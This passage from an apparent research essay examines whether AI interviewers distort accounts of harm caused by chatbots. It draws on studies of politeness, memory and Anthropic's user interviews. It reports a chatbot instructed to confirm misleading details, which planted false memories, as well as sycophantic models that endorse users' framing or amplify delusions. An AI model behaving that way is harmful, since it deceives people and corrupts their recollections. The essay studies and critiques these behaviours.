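To measure this directly, a researcher would send the same invitation under two names, assigned at random, and compare who replies and what they say. As a partial parallel from hiring, *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) cites work showing that job advertisements mentioning AI-led interviews often reduce people's intention to apply. That effect comes from naming the interviewer, though, and applicants may take the mention of AI as a sign of how the employer treats its staff.

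The users Chiu and Foote interviewed were warier of the companies than of their chatbots. Loyalty could therefore lead users to redirect their criticism rather than soften it, for example by defending the companion and blaming the company for changing it. A researcher who asked only "How do you feel about your companion?" would get a misleadingly positive answer.

The chatbot and the company are harder to tell apart when the interview opens inside the product. Chiu and Foote point out that the companion and the system that collects the data can't be clearly separated within the conversation. An in-product interviewer adds a third role, that of researcher. The user is probably logged in and may assume that the company can match the interview to their account. Someone who depends on the chatbot may worry about losing access to it if they complain. Others may treat the interview as customer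 support and stress whatever they want the company to fix. Anthropic lists demand characteristics among the limitations of its interviews.

An in-product invitation also misses everyone who has stopped using the product. People often leave because something went wrong, so the company would miss many of the reports it most needs, even if the remaining users were completely candid. Inviting former users by email would help and would cost little.

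### When people resent the question

People who have been harmed by a chatbot may not feel polite towards it. CASA allows for this, because social rules include reciprocity as well as politeness. In Takeuchi and Katagiri's first experiment, a computer gave people either helpful or unhelpful survival tips, and then they could help a computer in return. Both Japanese and American participants behaved in line with norms of reciprocity. Someone like Brooks may feel that he owes an AI interviewer nothing, or may want to retaliate. So CASA alone doesn't predict whether his account would be softer or harsher.

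The most extensive evidence of resentment comes from job applicants. Sakib and colleagues collected 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about interviews in which applicants record their answers for an AI system to assess. About a quarter of the entries concerned perceived disrespect, and 14% expressed acceptance. Disrespect accounted for 44% of the entries in the r/antiwork forum but only 14% in a career guidance forum, so the overall figure depends heavily on where people posted. The team also interviewed 17 people and found that frustration and distrust often led applicants to use workarounds or deception.

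Job applicants have more at stake than research participants. They can't easily refuse, and they deceive the system because they want the job. Someone invited to a voluntary interview about AI harm can close the window, so resentment seems more likely to reduce participation than to produce false accounts. In the smartphone study by Schober and colleagues, people were less willing to start an automated interview than a human one, even though they had no known grievance against machines.

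A few people object on principle. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), a study of software that suggests follow-up questions, quotes a participant who called AI questioning a human "very impolite and disrespectful". The participant thought humans should interview humans and AIs should interview AIs. This is one person's opinion, but the study found broader worries about respect, especially when interviewees are vulnerable.

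People who finish AI interviews rate them much more favorably. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), 86% of those who completed an AI-conducted survey had a neutral or positive experience. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), participants knew the interviewer was an AI and still rated it above the midpoint for politeness, clarity and impartiality. They rated its compassion lower, but still positively. Neither result includes people who refused or gave up. Gheyi and colleagues found some distrust even among people who completed the interview, although 88% of these participants were positive about how well they could express their experiences and opinions.

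Participants in the last two of these studies rated the AI interviewer on a separate questionnaire. If the politeness theory is right, their good ratings are less likely to be flattery than if the interviewer had asked for them itself.

Angry people who do take part might give harsher accounts to an AI than to a person. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* points out that an insult can't hurt the software, so they have less reason to hold back. But a harsher account isn't necessarily less accurate. If Brooks calls ChatGPT a liar when an AI asks and "a bit misleading" when a professor asks, the first description could be closer to the truth.

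Softening and resentment could also cancel out. If an AI interviewer led half of its participants to rate the chatbot one point higher on a ten-point scale and the other half to rate it one point lower, the average wouldn't change, and a researcher who compared only averages would conclude that the interviewer had no effect. The spread of the ratings would usually increase, so it's worth comparing that too, as Nass's team did for a different reason.

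### What researchers have tested with current models

Researchers have tested whether people will talk to AI interviewers built on language models, and how participants rate the interviewers afterwards. They have also asked people how human-like a language model seems, although Cohn and colleagues used a simulated model.

The central prediction, that people criticise a chatbot less when the same chatbot asks, appears to be untested with current models. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects CASA to apply to LLMs because they are still emerging and give more advanced social cues than desktop computers did. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a result, and the argument for it becomes weaker each year as more people get used to chatbots.

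It also seems that no study has directly tested the three relations, or what happens when the named sponsor of an AI interview is the company people are complaining about. Tirumala and colleagues list the effect of antipathy towards AI as an open question. The evidence of resentment comes mainly from hiring, and the systems applicants complained about weren't necessarily language models.

The missing politeness experiment would be cheap. A researcher could have people plan a trip with a chatbot that makes the same harmless but annoying mistake for everyone, such as booking a museum visit for a day it's closed. Five groups would then describe and rate the chatbot, either in the same chat, to a fresh copy of the model, to a different model from the same company, to another company's AI, or on a web form. About 175 people per group, or 875 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference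 of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. The sample should include plenty of people over 40. The experiment would show whether the effect from the 1990s still exists, but not how people talk about a chatbot they loved or one they lost their job because of.

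## Can an AI interviewer change the account it collects?

An AI interviewer can change an account, and the change can outlast the interview. In a 2024 experiment, researchers instructed a chatbot to ask misleading questions and then confirm the wrong answers, which led people to report things they had never seen. Other chatbots have followed a careful script and collected fuller accounts with few extra mistakes. The danger depends mainly on how the interviewer asks questions, and language models have some tendencies that make bad questions more likely.

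### How questions change what people remember

People reconstruct an event when they recall it, and they may include details they learned afterwards. A *leading question* suggests an answer or assumes something the person hasn't said. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates depended on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted".

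Feedback and repetition can also alter memory. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which confirming an invented answer made witnesses more likely to remember it as real, and more confident about it. It also cites research in which people who encountered the same false suggestion several times were more likely to remember witnessing what it described. Varying the context may strengthen this effect by making it harder for people to work out where the detail came from. A language model that keeps rephrasing a point could accidentally have the same effect.

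People can also change their answer while their memory stays the same, because they go along with an interviewer who seems to know better. The transcript looks the same whether or not the memory changed. But a changed memory also affects what the person says in later interviews, which would matter for someone like Brooks, who may have to describe the same events in court.

Researchers disagree about how far suggestion can change memory. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, researchers tried to convince people that they had got lost in a shopping centre as children. About 25% reported a false memory in the original study and 35% in a 2023 replication. However, Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis of the replication in which nobody had formed a fully false memory. Many participants had described real events or expressed serious doubts.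 Interviews about AI harm mostly depend on smaller details, such as who first suggested calling the police. One bad question might change someone's memory of such a detail, though it won't make them invent three weeks with a chatbot.

### A chatbot that confirmed false details

Chan's team randomly assigned 200 people to four groups of 50. Everyone watched a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. The control group then answered no questions until the memory test. The second group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script.

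The fourth group got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on the answers. When someone accepted a false detail, it told them they were right and elaborated, for example by adding that the camera had probably filmed the car. Everyone took a memory test that day, and 194 of them took it again a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details that participants reported as true:

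| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are the share of planted details that people accepted, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe them as percentages of people. On average, people in the GPT-4 group accepted 1.82 of the five details.

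The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference between them comes from the comments. That difference is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The scripted chatbot and the form didn't differ significantly, which suggests that moving a misleading question into a chat window has little effect by itself.

False memories in the GPT-4 group stayed constant over the week, while those in the control group nearly doubled, so the gap shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4. Forgetting may explain the rise in the control group, but the memory test could have contributed, because it also mentioned false details. For instance, it asked whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, when none did.

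On a scale from 0 to 3, average confidence in false memories was 1.02 in the GPT-4 group and 0.48 in the control group. Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. So a researcher reading the transcripts couldn't treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

Chan and colleagues partly blame *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because their chatbot also contradicted people. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this "does not coincide with the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend the false details, and participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot. An ordinary AI interviewer has no police records to cite. The experiment shows how much damage a bad interviewer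 can do, but not how often AI interviewers behave this way. It also tested a 2024 model, and a newer one might give false feedback more persuasively or refuse to give it.

People less familiar with chatbots formed more false memories, but so did people more familiar with AI in general, so it's hard to guess how heavy chatbot users would respond.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, a follow-up involving four of the same researchers, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, each of which had an honest and a misleading version. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false recollections. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in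 their memories overall, whereas the first experiment had found raised confidence in false ones. The follow-up extends the original finding to a different task, but no independent team seems to have replicated either experiment.

### A chatbot built on the cognitive interview

The *cognitive interview* is a method for helping cooperative witnesses remember more without suggesting details to them. *Protecting victim and witness statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021) cites evidence that it produces up to 40% more information than a standard police interview, with no loss of accuracy. However, it takes a long time, and interviewers find parts of it difficult. They are supposed to let the witness talk freely, but on average they interrupt within 2 to 10 seconds.

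A chatbot can wait for as long as the witness likes. The one that Minhas, Elphick and Shaw built works as follows:

1. It greets the witness and gives four rules: never guess, report everything, say if you don't remember, and say if you don't understand a question.
2. It asks the witness to return to the scene in their mind, including the surroundings and how they felt. These act as cues for other memories.
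3. It asks for everything the witness can recall, even details that seem trivial or incomplete.
4. It picks out people, places and times from the answer and asks about them: "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike."

The team left out the parts of the full method that have witnesses recount events in a different order and from another person's point of view, as well as the time to build rapport. The chatbot follows a mostly fixed sequence of questions and recognises keywords with software simpler than a language model.

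To test it, the team showed 127 people a short video in which a man presses a colleague for a date and hints that he could help with her promotion. Participants then reported the incident as if it had happened to them, using one of four tools. The first had a single open question. The second added a list of general follow-up questions, and the third asked those questions one at a time in a chat. The fourth was the full chatbot, with follow-ups based on what the person had written. The last column of the table is calculated from the averages:

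| Tool | Correct details | Correct descriptive details | Incorrect details | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 87% |
| Chat with general follow-ups | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 89% |
| Chat with tailored follow-ups | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 92% |

The full chatbot collected nearly four more correct details than one open question did, with hardly any more mistakes. It also collected about twice as many descriptive details, such as what people looked like, as the chat with general follow-ups. It collected more correct details in total than that chat, but the difference could be due to chance. The open question produced slightly fewer incorrect responses than the chatbot, although Minhas and colleagues write that their chatbot produced the fewest.

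The team excluded 33 people who misunderstood the task or wrote only one sentence in reply to the first question, though people who write one sentence are the ones who most need follow-up questions. The study also had no human interviewer for comparison. Nobody tried to mislead the participants, so the study shows that this chatbot added little contamination of its own, but does not show that it protects a memory against other people's suggestions.

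Collecting an account early may help with that, because recalling an event can stabilise the memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) showed 90 people a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third gave a brief account to a scripted chatbot, a third gave one to a person, and the rest gave none. A week later, human interviewers questioned everyone. People who had used the chatbot recalled 57 correct details on average, those who had talked to a person recalled 52, and the others recalled 38. Their accuracy was 89%, 90% and 85% respectively. Dando and Adam also write that early accounts reduced the number of invented details, but their table shows the fewest among people who had given no early account, so the effect on invented details is unclear.

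Ten minutes is unrealistic for most AI harms. Someone in Brooks's position doesn't realize for weeks that there is anything to report. But a support group could use a chatbot like this to take a first account the day someone gets in touch, which may be months before a researcher can talk to them.

### What a language model might add

Those two chatbots could write only what their designers had planned. A language model can comment on anything, and companies train it to be a helpful assistant, which is a different task from interviewing.

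Sycophancy is the habit researchers have measured most. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses a test that separates three forms of it: validating the user's emotions and views, giving vague replies instead of clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing uncritically. Vagueness hardly matters in an interviewer, which shouldn't be giving guidance, but accepting the user's framing matters a great deal. An interviewer has to work with the participant's view of events without endorsing it, and a small change in wording can make the difference. For example, "Tell me about when you felt it was alive" is fine, but "Tell me about when it came alive" endorses the delusion that the AI is alive.

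An AI interviewer that accepts a participant's framing is especially risky for someone who hasn't fully recovered from a delusional episode. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed the transcripts of 19 people who had severe delusional episodes while using chatbots, and found that users and chatbots amplified each other's false beliefs. Such an interviewer could continue that amplification.

Current models still differ a lot in how sycophantic they are. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used language models to score AI replies to people describing a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. Models tended to be more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. The ranking is only a rough guide to choosing an interviewer,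 because the scores came from language models and the replies were not interview questions.

Two other findings suggest that sycophancy could be a problem in interviews about harm. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context makes sycophancy worse, and distressed participants provide a lot of emotional context. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), people used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and its replies were often more sycophantic with that history than without it. An AI interviewer that starts with no chat history avoids some of this problem, but one that runs inside a product and remembers the user's old chats doesn't.

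A model may also suggest a cause or a diagnosis. If a participant describes sleepless nights and strange beliefs, the model might reply that this "sounds like a manic episode" or "AI psychosis". If the participant adopts the term, a researcher who later counts how many people describe their experience as psychosis will partly be counting the interviewer's suggestions. A diagnosis based on a few messages is also likely to be unreliable, since the clinicians in the study by Morrin and colleagues agreed only moderately on whether a written report described a delusion. The sycophancy studies above measure agreement and validation, so they don't show how often models suggest causes or diagnoses.

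They also don't show how often a model defends AI. For example, a model might respond to a complaint by saying that chatbots can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This advice is reasonable, but in an interview it implies that the participant was careless. A researcher could measure how much a model defends AI by giving it the same complaint about a chatbot, a doctor and a satnav, and checking whether it makes more excuses for the chatbot. Models can also err by agreeing with the participant, either condemning the chatbot as soon as the participant does or praising AI when the participant does, as InterviewBot did with one student.

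Companies train chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, typically with a helpline number and advice to talk to someone. If a participant mentions that she felt suicidal last year and is about to explain what the chatbot wrote to her, she may get this message instead of a follow-up question. She may then conclude that the subject is off limits. If this happens often, the most serious accounts will be the least complete. It's unclear how people react when a chatbot breaks off like this, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* calls for research on the effects of refusals and corrections in delusional conversations. Removing the response isn't a good solution, because a distressed participant may need help. Minhas and colleagues list their chatbot's inability to recognise a critical situation as a limitation.

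### One answer and three follow-ups

Suppose a retired bus driver named Colin came to believe that a chatbot was passing on messages from his dead sister. When asked what happened, he types: "It started telling me things only she would know. I stopped going out. It took me a while to see what was going on."

A leading probe would be "When did the chatbot first claim to be your sister?" Colin hasn't said that it claimed this, and he may have drawn the conclusion himself. If he answers "about the second week", his account now contains an accusation that came from the interviewer. A coder would probably record it as impersonation. If he answers the same question again in a later interview, he may sincerely remember the chatbot making the claim.

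A sycophantic AI interviewer might say, "That must have been terrifying. It manipulated you while you were grieving, and you were strong to break free. How did that feel?" This sounds kinder, but it tells Colin what he felt, why it happened, who was to blame and that he acted well. He may have found the messages comforting, or asked the chatbot to play his sister, and either would now be harder to admit. Guidelines for interviewing children treat even "That must have hurt" as suggestive if the child hasn't mentioned pain.

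A neutral probe would be "You said it told you things only she would know. Tell me more about that." Colin might remember that he had typed in several family stories a week earlier, or he might quote a nickname that he can't explain. Either answer would tell the researcher something in Colin's own words. But repeating his claim could sound like agreement if he still half believes it. Asking "What did it write?" would avoid that, and his chat log could confirm the answer.

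### Asking better questions

The simplest remedy is *free recall*, which means letting people tell the whole story in their own words before asking about anything specific. In the harassment study, the single open question produced the fewest mistakes but also the fewest correct details, so it works well as an opening but is not enough for a whole interview.

Open questions may draw out more information without making it more accurate. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 78 children aged six to eight watched a short film. An adult then asked them questions that either ChatGPT or an untrained interviewer had made up. Recommended questions, meaning open ones and those asking who, what, when or where, produced 1.58 correct details each, compared with 0.97 for other questions. They also produced slightly more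 mistakes (0.18 against 0.12), so roughly one detail in ten was wrong for both kinds of question.

ChatGPT asked only one fully open question in all 40 of its interviews. A researcher who wants free recall should therefore write the opening question into the guide rather than leave it to the model. Saving the participant's first answer separately also helps, because readers of the transcript can then see which details the participant gave before the interviewer had suggested anything.

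Telling a model not to ask leading questions isn't enough. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo that instruction and had it interview simulated children. It averaged 17.7 questions that guidelines discourage and 8.7 that they recommend, while professionals averaged 6.8 and 18.8. The discouraged questions included yes-or-no and repeated questions as well as suggestive ones. Software classified the model's questions and people classified the professionals'. The two methods agreed only moderately, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

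Researchers can fix the wording of the questions a study's findings depend on and have the software display it exactly. A prepared question such as "What, if anything, did the chatbot say about itself?" is better than one a model invents on the spot. This seems technically easy. Tirumala and colleagues found no reports of invented or out-of-order questions in three studies where AI voice interviewers ran scripted surveys, although problems can go unreported. Questions with fixed wording can still be biased. The misleading questions in Chan's experiment were all written in advance, and the chatbot that asked them planted false details. Someone who doesn't share the researcher's expectations should read the interview guide before the study starts.

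The system needs to check the remaining follow-ups before the participant sees them. A second model could compare each draft with the transcript and check whether the draft contains a fact, cause or judgement that the participant hasn't expressed. If it does, the system would send "Tell me more about that" instead. Ivey and colleagues define leading questions similarly, but they count them only to score interviews, so their study doesn't show how much blocking such questions would improve the accounts.

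A separate checker might do better than the interviewer itself. When Järvilehto and colleagues gave GPT-4 short written excerpts and asked for one follow-up question to each, 67.8% of its questions were open invitations, compared with 5.4% of psychologists' questions. The same family of models did badly in live interviews, so a model may handle a single question better than a whole conversation, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

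A person could check the follow-up questions instead. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, GPT-4o proposed one to three follow-ups and a researcher chose or edited one. This should catch subtler problems, but it's slow, and participants may disclose less if they know somebody is reading along.

Whoever checks the interviewer's questions should also check its comments, since comments caused the extra false details in Chan's experiment. A cautious team could have the interviewer say only "Thank you" between questions. Participants would probably find this colder, and some might write less.

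## What can a company's AI interviews with its own users show about harm?

A company's AI interviews with its own users can show which problems active users notice and are willing to describe, and can collect thousands of accounts in dozens of languages. They can't show how common a harm is, because the people hurt worst may have stopped using the product and the questions so far have mostly been about topics other than harm. The main examples come from Anthropic, which uses a version of its chatbot, Claude, to interview people about AI.

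### Two studies

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a first test on 1,250 people: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions. They came from crowdworker platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, but all of them had another main job. Claude drafted an interview plan, human researchers edited it, and Claude then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes about using AI at work. A human researcher and Claude analysed the transcripts together, and Anthropic published all the transcripts with the participants' consent.

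In the general sample, 55% were anxious about what AI would do to their future, and 69% mentioned a stigma attached to using AI at work. Concrete losses are harder to find in the results, though a voice actor said that parts of the trade had essentially died, and a creative director said they no longer needed a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day. We know about the photographer's loss only because the director, who saved the money, mentioned it.

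The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is much larger. Anthropic invited Claude users through a pop-up during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took the interview. Anthropic writes that it invited everyone with an account, but the instructions it published at the time limited the study to Free, Pro and Max users who had signed up at least two weeks earlier.

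The AI interviewer asked what people had last used a chatbot for, what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. Then it asked whether AI could be developed in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked representative quotes, which staff checked for identifying details. The most common concern was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). About 11% worried about wellbeing and dependency, 11% worried about chatbots being too agreeable, and 11% had no concerns.

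Some participants criticised Claude even though Claude was interviewing them. One American blamed it for reinforcing a distorted view of their family and said it "should have been more critical of me". A South Korean user who had confided in Claude during a quarrel with a friend, and then lost the friend, told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." So at least one person criticised the chatbot while treating the interviewer as the same individual. The study can't show how many other participants held back criticism.

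### Harms seen and harms expected

Anthropic also had Claude look through each interview for five pairs of benefits and harms, and judge whether the person was speaking from experience or about what they expected. These are the harms:

| Harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it | Expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers that get in the way of good decisions | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Losing time to AI, or getting busier because of it | 18% | 17% | 1% |
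| Economic displacement | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| Weaker thinking or skills | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |

Anthropic concludes that, on most of these topics, people speak from experience about benefits and more hypothetically about harms. This is true of displacement, but not of the everyday problems in the first two rows. About 94% of those who mentioned losing time had experienced it, compared with 74% of those who mentioned saving time.

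Participants counted as having "seen" a harm even if they had only watched it happen to somebody else, so the 8% in the table isn't the share of users whose own thinking has suffered. Educators, for example, were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to have seen people's thinking get weaker, presumably in their students. Each participant also counts only once, whether they are a teacher who has watched a whole class stop trying or a student who finds it a little harder to write essays.

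The categories also mix mild problems with severe ones. The category for overly agreeable chatbots includes chatbots that encourage delusions, so it could cover both someone who finds Claude's compliments annoying and someone who ended up in hospital after a chatbot agreed with their delusion.

Even so, about 4,000 people (5% of 80,508) say they have seen emotional dependence on AI. Few research groups could find that many by other means. A company with permission to contact them again could invite a small random sample to talk to an experienced human interviewer, who could find out what "dependence" meant in each case.

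### Questions about something else

The published question on concerns is about how AI might be developed, not what has already gone wrong. Brooks could truthfully answer that companies should make chatbots less flattering, without mentioning his three weeks with ChatGPT. He might tell that story if Claude asked a follow-up question that led to it.

One participant's copy of the interview shows how easily a harm can stay hidden. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, an app developer published the conversation they had with the AI interviewer on 9 December 2025. The interviewer first asked them not to share anything private, such as health details, and then asked about hopes and good experiences. When asked about concerns, the developer talked about tools that override what the user asked for, and said they had "not explicitly" experienced this beyond the examples they had given. They described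 being harmed only when the interviewer asked whether there was anything else. A couple of years earlier, while ill and stressed, they had confided in a chatbot that encouraged them to keep spiralling, and they spent a few days in a bad mental state.

The AI interviewer then asked how companies should design AI systems to prevent this. It didn't ask which chatbot was involved or what it had written, so the account had little detail. It also described the episode as "losing your sense of self", which the developer hadn't said. This is a single transcript from someone who chose to publish it, and other interviews may have gone better. But without that last question, the interview would have contained no report of harm.

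Anthropic gives two figures for unreliability, perhaps partly because some people bring up harms outside the question about concerns. The 27% figure comes from answers to that question, while the 37% figure counts everyone who discussed the problem substantively anywhere in the interview. The definitions also differ, since the higher figure is about mistakes that get in the way of decisions. Both figures may be correct, but the ten-point gap between them is larger than the gap between any two regions of the world in the share of people who worry about jobs.

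The web form behind the 185 reports of delusions and other harms is a clearer example of how reports can miss information that nobody asked for. According to Morrin and colleagues, 54.7% of people reporting on themselves mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of people reporting on somebody else. The second group's form didn't ask about previous diagnoses. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that the two groups were describing very different patients.

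Anthropic has since asked about topics closer to harm. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and also used the AI interviewer to talk to participants. Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) reports that 535 people discussed their skills, and 15% of them named one that had got worse. The figure was 25% among those aged 18 to 24 and 7% among those aged 45 or over. In the larger study, only 8% had seen thinking or skills decline, whether in themselves or in other people. The participants were different and the second study paid them, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, people probably report more of a problem when the interview is about it. They also reported more benefits, with 80% naming a skill that AI had helped them to improve or learn.

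Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first may have led people in the larger study to dwell on the positive and on tensions between their hopes and fears. In reply, it mainly argues that the interview's structure didn't cause the tensions. People who mentioned a benefit were 1.6 to 3.0 times as likely as others to mention the matching harm. Anthropic argues that this factor would be about the same for all five pairs if the structure had caused the pattern. It adds that people who were excited about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about being unable to get it, whereas one would expect enthusiasts to defend what they like.

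This is a reasonable argument against a crude order effect, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed. Suppose that 24% of participants would have brought up emotional dependence in a neutral interview, but half of them leave it out because the conversation has been so cheerful, so the total falls to 12%. If this happens equally often among people who value emotional support and people who don't, both groups' rates halve, and the factor of 3 between them is the same as if nobody had left it out.

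The question's wording alone could also produce uneven factors. Because the question is about what would go against the participant's own vision, someone who dreams of an AI that listens to them is likely to think of dependence, while someone who dreams of starting a business may think of unreliable software instead of unemployment.

An experiment would be better than this argument. The AI interviewer could ask a random half of participants about bad experiences first and the other half about hopes first. With 40,000 people in each half, Anthropic could reliably detect a difference of less than one percentage point in the share who mention dependence.

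It would also help to know what Claude was told to look for. In the study of professionals, Anthropic put its hypotheses about each group into the AI interviewer's instructions. This could lead the interviewer to probe for answers that fit them, as a human interviewer who knew the hypotheses might. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, note that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in the larger study. They also argue that an AI interviewer can't reflect on how its own assumptions shape a conversation. Even if that's true, readers who had the instructions could partly judge for themselves how those assumptions shaped the interviews. They can at least read what the interviewer asked the 1,250 professionals.

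### Who was there to answer

Everyone in the larger study was still using Claude, and Anthropic describes them as people who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. The Decoder's *Claude survey* points out that the sample also leaves out enterprise accounts, so it misses people whose employers gave them the tool to get existing work done faster, some of whom would presumably have had complaints. Distrust of the company could keep others away. In a separate Anthropic survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

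Sampling active users doesn't bias every figure in the same direction. A harm that makes people quit will look rarer than it is, but a harm that keeps them coming back may look more common. The odds of a harm, meaning the number of people with it divided by the number without it, change like this:

odds in the sample = true odds × *k*

Here *k* is a harmed person's chance of ending up in the sample divided by everyone else's chance. For simplicity, this example assumes that the 5% who had seen emotional dependence were all describing themselves. If dependent people were half as likely as others to take part, because many had deliberately stopped using chatbots, the true figure would be about 9.5%. If they were twice as likely, because they were always online when the pop-up appeared, it would be about 2.6%. Random sampling error with 80,508 people is only about 0.15 percentage points either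 way, so the 5% could easily be mistaken for a precise estimate.

A follow-up survey can measure change only in the people who complete it. In the wellbeing study, 624 of the 2,192 participants completed the follow-up in September. Diario TI's article *Anthropic* reports that people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. Among those who completed the follow-up, average confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24.

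News's *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline. That finding is weakest for people whose use fell sharply, since they are the most likely to be missing from the data. Perhaps some of them quit because they felt their skills slipping, or because they got bored. September is also when many young people start a course or a job, which could shake their confidence. The study can't separate these explanations without a group of people who don't use Claude. Anthropic is preparing a study that will include young non-users.

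### When Claude codes the answers

Anthropic had Claude sort the 80,000 interviews because people couldn't read them all quickly. Even a small error rate in the sorting can ruin an estimate of a rare harm, though it hardly matters for common topics.

Two numbers describe how well a coder works. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases it catches, and *specificity* is the share of other interviews it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 1% of 80,000 interviews describe a delusion, and that the coder has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%:

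| | Coder flags the interview | Coder doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a delusion | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Doesn't describe one | 2,376 | 76,824 | 79,200 |
| Total | 3,016 | 76,984 | 80,000 |

The coder flags 3.8% of the interviews, nearly four times the true share, and only about a fifth of the flagged interviews (21%) really describe a delusion. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the total:

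true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.77 / 77, or 1%. But if the researcher estimates the specificity at 96.5% when it is really 97%, the formula gives about 0.35%, and an estimate of 97.5% gives about 1.6%. So the correction works only with a very accurate estimate of specificity, which requires people to read thousands of interviews.

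The same coder would do well on a common topic. If a quarter of participants really worried about unreliability, it would flag 22% of participants, and 90% of those flags would be right. The small figures in the published results, such as the 3% who raised harms to children and vulnerable groups, therefore call for the most caution. A coder with a specificity of 97% could produce that 3% even if nobody had mentioned the subject. These error rates are only an example, and Claude may well be more accurate.

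High overall agreement with human coders doesn't show that a model can reliably identify rare harms. Pew Research Center used a language model to code open-ended survey answers, revising the prompt several times until the model matched human coders on 89% of them. In the appendix to an earlier study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic reports 84% to 94% agreement between people and Claude, depending on the category. These are good results for ordinary topics. But the coder in the table agrees with the truth on 97% of interviews, and a coder that never flagged anything would agree on 99%.

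Pew also gives an F1 score of 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right. It is more informative about rare categories, and the coder in the table would score only 0.34.

People have the same trouble with rare events. In Morrin and colleagues' study, pairs of clinicians coded the 185 reports and agreed 93.5% of the time on whether the person had harmed others. But the kappa was only 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did much better on hospital admission (0.74) and suicidal thoughts (0.77), which people tend to state outright. A third clinician settled the disagreements, but that would not be practical for 80,000 reports.

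A company could still have people read every interview that the model flagged. In the example, they would read 3,016 interviews and keep 640. Finding the 160 that the model missed is harder, because they are among nearly 77,000 unflagged interviews, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two.

Coding errors distort comparisons between groups less than they distort totals, provided the coder makes mistakes at the same rate in each group. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, found that people were more likely to see AI as a threat to their own job if Claude already did more of that job's tasks. For every 10 percentage points more of the tasks that Claude did, perceived threat was 1.3 points higher. A coder like the one in the table would shrink this difference by about a quarter, so the real difference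 might be nearer 1.7 points.

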